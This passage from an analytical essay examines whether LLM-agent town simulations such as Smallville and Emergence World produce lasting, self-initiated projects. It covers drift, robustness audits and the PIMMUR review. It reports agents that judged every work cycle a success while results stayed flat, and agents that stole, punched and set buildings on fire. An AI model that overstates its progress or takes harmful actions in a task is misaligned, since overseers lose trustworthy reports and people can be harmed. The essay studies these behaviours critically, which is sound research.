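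Shortening the prompt did little to reduce repetition. In one version, which replaced the full history with a summary and the last three days of actions, 71.0% of actions were near-duplicates, compared with 73.5% when the prompt included the full history. Setbacks seem to have helped more, because a failed experiment gives a character something new to do. When the researchers stopped choosing at random between good and bad outcomes, the share of actions that did not turn out as stated fell from 49% to 19%, and exact repeats rose from 2.0% to 8.0%.

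Measures of consistency can miss that characters have run out of projects, because a character who takes one break after another is very consistent. When *E2SIM*'s characters could no longer form new medium-term goals, many of them ran out of projects, but their score for acting in line with their own history rose from 53.6 to 58.5 out of 100.

An agent may also recognise that it is stuck and carry on. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes agents that ran a consumer website for about six weeks and judged their own work. They accepted all 57 work cycles they evaluated, while measures such as sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. The agents noticed the stagnation, but they counted a new analysis as success, even when it was an analysis of the stagnation. After the operators switched to an outside check on real results, the agents moved from analysis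 to releasing work in the next cycles. This was a single case without a control, but it shows why an agent's own report of progress is poor evidence that a project is succeeding.

### Drift

Park and colleagues noticed a mild form of drift in Smallville. Many characters had lunch at the café at first, but as they learned about more places, some began going to the bar, which the designers had meant for get-togethers later in the day. This happened without any malfunction, because the model had more options to choose from in the characters' memories and picked less typical ones. A project could drift in the same way. Isabella's party, for example, could have changed if she had acted on every suggestion for it.

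The model's own habits may influence the direction of drift. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved towards a style particular to that model, whatever the topic. When different models debated, Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. In Smallville, one model wrote every character, so no neighbour could bring a different model's habits to the conversation.

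Ko and Geiping's main score for how distinct these styles are is weaker evidence than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies. That distance can be broken down as

average squared distance = spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between their centres

so the ratio is at least 1 even if the two models' replies are indistinguishable. Their repeated runs are more convincing, because selected models returned to similar endpoints each time.

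Researchers also have to avoid causing the drift they want to measure. *SPASM* (2026) asks the model fixed questions about the persona before each turn and tracks how much the answers change. It asks them in a separate call, so the answers never enter the conversation. The same method could track a project by asking a copy of Isabella every hour what she is working towards, although characters can describe plans that they don't carry out. *MicroVerse* similarly notes that its characters' revised profiles show a change in how they describe themselves, but not necessarily in their values or conduct.

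Wu and colleagues warn that researchers may also mistake drift for emergent behaviour. If one character's traits change and that character influences others, the whole group's behaviour may shift.

### Fifteen days in Emergence World

The company Emergence AI set out to observe such changes over a longer period. *Emergence World*, published in May 2026, describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations and a planned run of 15 days. The company set up five versions of the town, each with ten agents. Four versions each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

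Each agent had a role, such as resource strategist or conflict mediator, and a "north star" to pursue. It had three memory systems: an automatic log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships. It could use more than 120 tools, including ones for voting, writing blog posts, punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings.

Energy fell constantly, and the prompt included the warning "YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%". Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and could earn more by pitching its achievements to the others, who voted on the awards. Proposals at the town hall needed 70% approval and could amend the constitution, create agents or remove them.

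| World | Survivors out of 10 | Violations as a share of actions | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0.0% | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | Violations rose throughout the run |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | All agents died within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | The most votes of any world |

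The company ran each version "several times" but doesn't say how many, and the figures come from one representative run per world. It reports that the overall pattern was consistent between runs but the numbers varied.

The totals are less certain than the pattern. The paper counts 237 violations in the mixed world, while the company's online account, also called *Emergence World*, gives 352 crimes there. The online account also lists 683 crimes for Gemini, 183 for Grok, two for GPT-5-mini and none for Claude. The paper reports both 28 and 56 arsons by one agent, Flora. The larger figure is close to 55, the total for all the agents in the mixed world, so it may be a count for the whole town.

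### Where the agents' projects came from

Much of what the agents did has a close match in the text that the designers supplied.

| Activity | Closest supplied text or rule |
|---|---|
| Flora's tax on inactive agents (Claude world) | Flora's role was to push for taxes and an economy that would "punish inaction" |
| Punching | The prompt listed it as a way to restore influence, then called violence criminal |
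| Stealing credits | Agents needed credits to recharge their energy |
| Flora's arson (mixed world) | There was a tool for arson, and Flora's role mentioned ways to "destabilize rivals" |
| Lovely's monument to dead agents (mixed world) | Lovely's role was to preserve shared history, and there was a tool for placing bricks |
| Mira's vote for her own removal | The town hall could remove agents |

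Survival pressure explains the thefts better than the fires, because the prompt didn't list arson as a way to gain energy or influence. The tool's description did supply a motive, since it reserved arson for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Flora, who ran on Gemini in the mixed world, burned three buildings on day 4 and twelve on day 12. Nothing in the instructions required a campaign that long. Flora may have had a lasting aim, or each fire may have led to quarrels that prompted the next. The agents in the all-Claude world had the same tools and need for energy but committed no crimes, so the arson also depended on a model inclined to use those tools.

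The widely reported self-deletion appears only in the company's online account. According to this account, Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal after governance and relationships had broken down, and called it "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The account doesn't identify who proposed the removal, so the idea may not have been hers. The vote did go against her prompt, which made living and thriving part of her ultimate goal, but a single vote is little evidence that she had held an aim for days.

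Lovely's monument is a better candidate for a self-initiated project. Lovely, who ran on Claude, placed 47 bricks in five columns to commemorate agents who had died. The role called for rituals and shared history but did not mention a monument, and the deaths happened during the run.

Another project in the mixed world was recorded as finished when it wasn't, as with the imaginary bagel. The agents proposed creating a new member called Lux, and the town hall listed the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days on a welcome protocol and a letter to Lux.

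The company also argues that agents picked up norms from their neighbours, which it calls normative drift. Its main example is Kade, a Claude agent who committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world and three in 4,122 in the mixed world. All three were against Flora on day 10, after she had burned Kade's home, which looks more like retaliation than gradual change. Even if Kade had been as prone to violations in the Claude world as in the mixed one, there would be about a 26% chance of seeing none in 1,826 independent actions.

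Grok's violation rate fell much further, from 4.6% in its own world to 0.4% in the mixed one. The company suggests that peaceful neighbours restrained the Grok agents, but the roles Grok ran also changed. In the mixed world it ran only three of the ten roles, and these did not include the conflict mediator, whose description encouraged physical confrontations.

### Remedies

Several remedies move some of the record-keeping out of the model's memory. *Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026) proposes a ledger of accepted events to stop imagined events from being treated as facts too early. The bagel would enter the ledger only if the villager had actually obtained one. The design also records lasting commitments and classifies each scene as complete, incomplete, interrupted or deferred. Isabella could then put off inviting someone without the software losing the invitation or treating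 it as sent.

Wang and colleagues keep the records of what an agent did but discard the lessons after each task, so that mistaken lessons don't return. This method had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and test. Smallville's designers could apply it by deleting reflections after use. Klaus would be less likely to get stuck on an early conclusion, but he would also lose conclusions that might help him develop a project.

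Training can make a persona more stable. *Point of Order* (2025) compared prompted and specially trained models in simulations of civic deliberation, using a classifier to identify the speakers. The classifier's accuracy changed between early and late turns by an average of 0.128 for the prompted models and 0.080 for the trained ones. The trained models were steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons. Training suits a character's way of speaking better than a short-lived plan, such as a party next week.

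### Forgetting an aim and failing to act on it

If Isabella forgot her party, she may still have meant to hold it, because people forget errands that they fully intended to do. Researchers could check by putting the missing memory back into her prompt. If she resumed the preparations, the fault was in retrieval.

But her recovery would also show how much the aim depended on the record. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* describes restarting a world with two agents' memories and conversations swapped. From the next turn, each agent behaved like the one whose history it had received, despite keeping its own persona. Any lasting aim in such a system belongs to the model, the memory and the software together. A retrieval failure is therefore a failure of the agent, but it is not evidence that the agent was incapable of having the aim.

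Poor memory can't explain every case. The prompts in Emergence World displayed each agent's energy level and warned that the agent would die at zero. According to the company, the GPT-5-mini agents still failed to take the actions they needed to survive, and all of them died within seven days. They may have been bad at planning how to earn credits, but the aim of staying alive was still in their prompts.

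Loops are stronger evidence against a lasting aim, because the agent has the relevant memories and keeps acting, but the results don't affect what it does next. Researchers could test for this by completing a task for the agent. Suppose another character delivered all of Isabella's invitations and told her so. If she moved on to the decorations, she would be responding to the state of her project. If she kept inviting the same people even though the news was in her prompt, she would only be repeating a step.

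## How claims of emergence are tested

Several processes could produce a log in which 13 characters in a simulated town knew about a party and five attended. The characters may have remembered an invitation and passed it on, the planner may have kept the party in their schedules, or the model may have sent them to a café because people in stories go to cafés on Valentine's Day. Itkin came close to the same totals with two formulas and no planner. Barrie and Törnberg's objection to the naming game, that the source can't be identified from the result alone, also applies here.

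A reader also cannot tell from a single log which events would happen again. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* lists Smallville among the findings that rest on one run. The paper's own 50-agent world ran ten times from identical starting conditions, and 32 of 37 measures stayed stable. Pairs of agents that kept in touch in at least five of those runs were 2.7 times as common as expected from the agents' general sociability. Only five runs would have been too few to detect this pattern, and it appeared with only one combination of model and personas.

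Repeating a simulation separates regular results from accidents, but it doesn't identify their cause. If a prompt pushes agents towards a result, they will produce that result every time. Researchers therefore also have to examine the prompts, then change something and run the simulation again.

### The PIMMUR review

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examined 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six requirements for studies that use language-model agents to draw conclusions about human groups. The requirements grew out of a pilot review of 39 papers.

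| Principle | Requirement | Studies failing | Open-ended societies failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or role | 14.6% | 0% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures that researchers supply | 7.4% | 0% |
| Memory | Agents carry a record from one round to the next | 16.5% | 0% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents towards the expected result | 53.3% | 62.5% |
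| Unawareness | Models can't recognise the experiment from its instructions | 62.3% | 12.5% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people | 63.9% | 100% |

Overall, 91.1% of the studies failed at least one test and only 14 studies passed all six. The percentages leave out studies that published too little information to judge, so the true failure rates are probably higher. The last column covers only ten studies, all of the type of simulation closest to Smallville.

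Minimal control and unawareness matter most for the origin of a character's project, because they concern whether the behaviour came from the prompt or from what the model already knew. A study fails the test for minimal control if, without a given instruction, the simulation would still run but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. A study of rumours can instruct characters to talk to neighbours, but not to "demonstrate confirmation bias".

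The researchers tested for unawareness by showing each study's instructions to six recent models and asking them to name the phenomenon under study and describe how it works. A study failed if at least three models could do both. Prisoner's Dilemma experiments are easy to recognise. Simulations of open-ended towns did much better, probably because they don't resemble a single textbook experiment.

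Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reported this review's findings that models identified a study's purpose in 65.2% of tests and that 50.6% of prompts contained constraints that could determine the outcome. Both figures are in the September 2026 version of the paper. They differ slightly from those in the table because they average the six models' separate verdicts, while the table counts a study as failing when at least half the models marked it as failing.

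The 50.6% figure is a rough estimate. GPT-5.6 Terra objected to 72% of the instructions, while Gemini 3.7 Flash objected to 27%. On 33 simulations that people also judged, the models' agreement with them averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models often objected to personality traits that the human judges considered a normal part of a persona. These results support the conclusion that steering is common, but not that it affects almost exactly half of all prompts.

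Models from GPT-4o's generation identified 50.8% of the experiments in the pilot review. Newer models are probably better at this, although the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of papers.

### Five experiments run again

The researchers then repeated five published experiments, first as designed and then with changes to meet the principles.

| Experiment | Main change | Original design | Revised design |
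|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believed it | 33% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents had personas and inferred relationships from conversation | 61% of groups were "balanced" | 34% |
| Telephone game | No instruction to be as accurate as possible | Slower distortion | Faster distortion |
| Following the majority | Agents talked to peers instead of reading a count of their answers | More changes of answer | Fewer |
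| Growth of a friendship network | Agents talked instead of reading each other's number of friends | A few agents had many friends | Same pattern |

The experiment on friends and enemies tested an old theory that people prefer balanced relationships, such as two friends sharing an enemy. Conversation alone made almost no difference. Varied personas lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points, and hiding the relationships that revealed the theory lowered it by 26. In the original version, agents often named the theory in their reasoning, so at least some of the apparent social process was the model recognising a textbook example of the theory.

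The reported phenomena mostly weakened in the paper's results, although its abstract says they "often vanish or reverse". A third of the agents still believed the fake news, and the friendship network kept its shape. The researchers chose five experiments that had failed on minimal control or unawareness, so the results can't show how often a typical finding would weaken. None of the five was a simulated town.

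### Robustness audits

A result can also depend on a choice that researchers regarded as trivial. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, propose that researchers deliberately vary such choices and limit their claims to results that hold across the variations. They demonstrated this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation, running each version 30 times.

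| Choice varied | Simulation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Persona as prose or as a bulleted list | Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation differed by 76 percentage points |
| Moral wording of the rules | Prisoner's Dilemma | More cooperation |
| Layout of past moves | Prisoner's Dilemma | Usually under 10 points |
| Starting network more divided by opinion | Social network | Contact within opinion groups rose from 46% to about 54% |
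| Opinions of the best-connected agents | Social network | Contact within groups ranged from 69% to 76% |
| Ten recommended posts instead of five | Social network | Contact within groups rose from 54% to 57% |
| Length of memory, or how often agents act | Social network | No significant change |

Changing the layout of a persona produced a 76-point difference in GPT-5.2, close to the one that *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* reports for a similar change. The difference was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only the DeepSeek model would have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

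The small effects of memory don't count against the memory explanation of Smallville, because Ye and colleagues changed how much history agents saw and how the software presented it, but never removed it. The agents in the social network also had no opinions that could change and no event like Smallville's party to remember.

Sensitivity is sometimes appropriate, and Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that should matter from changes that shouldn't. News of an epidemic should affect a party, and we can learn from its effect in Choi and colleagues' reruns about the conditions under which the party takes place. If rewriting Isabella's description as a bulleted list cancelled the party, we would have good reason to think the original result depended on formatting.

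They also ask for stronger audits of claims about why something happened, such as the claim that memory and interaction produced Smallville's party, than of research meant only to generate ideas. Auditing every choice would take a lot of resources, so they suggest testing the choices most likely to undermine the claim and listing the rest as untested.

### Testing a proposed cause

An audit can show that a pattern is stable without showing what produces it. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, test a proposed cause by adding it to the simulation. They first check that the simulation runs correctly and leaves room for the outcome to change. They then add one sentence to every agent's profile and compare the result with a run that uses the same model, wording and starting conditions but lacks that sentence. Over N such pairs,

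effect = (1/N) Σ (outcome with the sentence − outcome without it)

One of the four simulations modelled a street of 32 homes in mid-century America. Without any added sentence, 5.8% of white households and 3.4% of Black households moved away every six months, a gap of 2.4 points. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the family would rather not live where most neighbours were unlike them, the gap grew to 6.0 points. Across all four simulations, 12 of 23 added sentences had the predicted effect.

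The next step is to check whether the proposed mechanism caused the effect. In a simulation of group contributions, the researchers added a sentence about doing what the people around you do. Average contributions rose by 1.76 credits from a baseline of 5.93. Generosity spreading between agents could also raise the average, but this rise was already there in the first round, before any agent had seen what others gave. The sentence had made agents more generous at the start, so the early rise could not have come from imitation.

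The same check would work in Smallville. If a character's plan to visit the café came before any memory of the invitation, the invitation didn't cause the plan, even if the character was among the guests.

Wording is also a problem. Liu and colleagues wrote 26 versions of a sentence about disliking unequal outcomes, and half of them moved contributions in the opposite direction to the prediction. The number of comparisons also matters. Four comparisons were nearly always enough to identify the strongest of five causes, but samples of twenty reproduced all the study's conclusions only 52% of the time.

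Researchers can also add or remove parts of the software, not just sentences. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* starts with agents that only summarise what they have observed and assess their situation, then adds a persona and reasoning about other people. Altera did something similar in Minecraft when it removed the social module. Smallville's own ablation study is less comparable because it switched components off only for the interviews.

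### In defence of seeded events

A strict ban on steering would rule out most experiments, because researchers have to put something into a simulation to see what follows. A study of how news spreads, for instance, has to introduce some news. *The PIMMUR Principles* therefore allows some steering, such as using selfish agents in a study of how selfish people behave, but it doesn't allow them in a general study of cooperation.

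By that standard, Isabella's starting intention rules out the claim that she thought of the party herself, but it is a legitimate starting point for a study of invitations. Park and colleagues measured how the news spread and who came, and had scripted neither. The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison town without the intention.

The naming-game researchers defend their work similarly in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, arguing that training data can spoil some experiments but not all. This seems right, but whether it has spoiled a particular experiment still depends on the details of that experiment.

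Wu and colleagues would limit the conclusions drawn from simulations instead of the experiments themselves. They consider simulations most reliable for broad group patterns, less reliable for exact proportions, and least reliable for the paths of individual agents. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, 18 kept to broad patterns. These limits concern what simulations show about people, so Isabella's log is still the right evidence for where her project came from, even though it is poor evidence of how café owners behave.

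### An illustrative experiment on the party

The following design is an illustration of how these methods could be combined. It varies four things.

| Factor | Original setting | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Isabella starts with the intention to hold a party | She doesn't |
| Memory | Characters keep their memories | Every game hour, the software deletes their new memories but keeps their descriptions, any seed and the day's schedule |
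| Planner | The model writes a schedule each morning | The model chooses one action at a time, with a list of the past hour's actions |
| Persona | Isabella has her own description | She and the painter Rajiv exchange descriptions but keep their names, homes and acquaintances |

Four factors with two settings each make 2⁴ = 16 conditions, so running each condition five times would take 80 runs of the town. Each of the five runs would use a different wording of the descriptions and the seed, and the same five wordings would be used in every condition. Researchers would have to remove any mention of the party from the descriptions, because it would act as a seed in the towns meant to have none.

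Researchers testing for emergence should rename the characters and choose an ordinary date. Newer models may have been trained on accounts of Isabella's party, and the date 14 February itself strongly suggests a party. An unusual starting time, such as 3:40 pm, would help distinguish guests who remembered the invitation from customers who happened to come in.

The five explanations predict different results.

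| Explanation | No seed | Memory wiped | Planner off | Personas exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and interaction | Any gatherings depend on who met whom | Few guests | Guests still come, perhaps less punctually | The party goes ahead |
| Written personas | Characters pursue what their descriptions mention | Their main aims survive | Their main aims survive | Isabella turns to painting and neglects the party |
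| Planning procedure | Other scheduled activities last just as well | Arrangements already in the day's schedule survive | Preparations stall | Projects last about as long as before |
| Familiar stories | Similar gatherings appear anyway | Preparations continue, but details no longer match | The usual steps still follow one another | Much the same party |
| Engineered drives | Nobody starts a gathering | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |

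The first column matters most for self-initiated projects. If characters in the unseeded towns organised gatherings, researchers could trace each idea to its first mention. If the gatherings were also very similar across towns, the model's stock plots would be a likely source. The unseeded towns would also provide a baseline for how many customers visit the café at that hour.

Combining the factors has an advantage over removing one component at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven guests come when the town has both memory and a planner, and one comes in each of the other three combinations. Removing memory costs six guests, and so does removing the planner. The two losses add up to twelve guests, although only seven came. The explanation is that each component is useful only with the other, which the interaction term measures:

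(7 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 6

If the components worked independently, the term would be zero.

Choi and colleagues' ordinary runs, with 8, 6 and 8 guests, allow a rough estimate of how precise the experiment would be. Their standard deviation, s, is about 1.15. For a comparison between two conditions with n = 5 runs each, the standard error is

s × √(2/n) = 1.15 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.73 guests

With five runs per condition, a difference of one and a half guests would be about twice the standard error. Comparing all the seeded towns that keep their memories with all those that lose them gives 20 runs on each side and a standard error of about 0.36 guests. These standard errors are estimated from only three runs, and attendance may vary more once the wording changes. Five runs per condition would probably reveal a collapse in attendance, but not a stable preference for particular guests.

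The design tests the drive explanation only weakly, because none of the 16 conditions includes a need for company. Adding that need as a fifth factor would double the number of conditions to 32.
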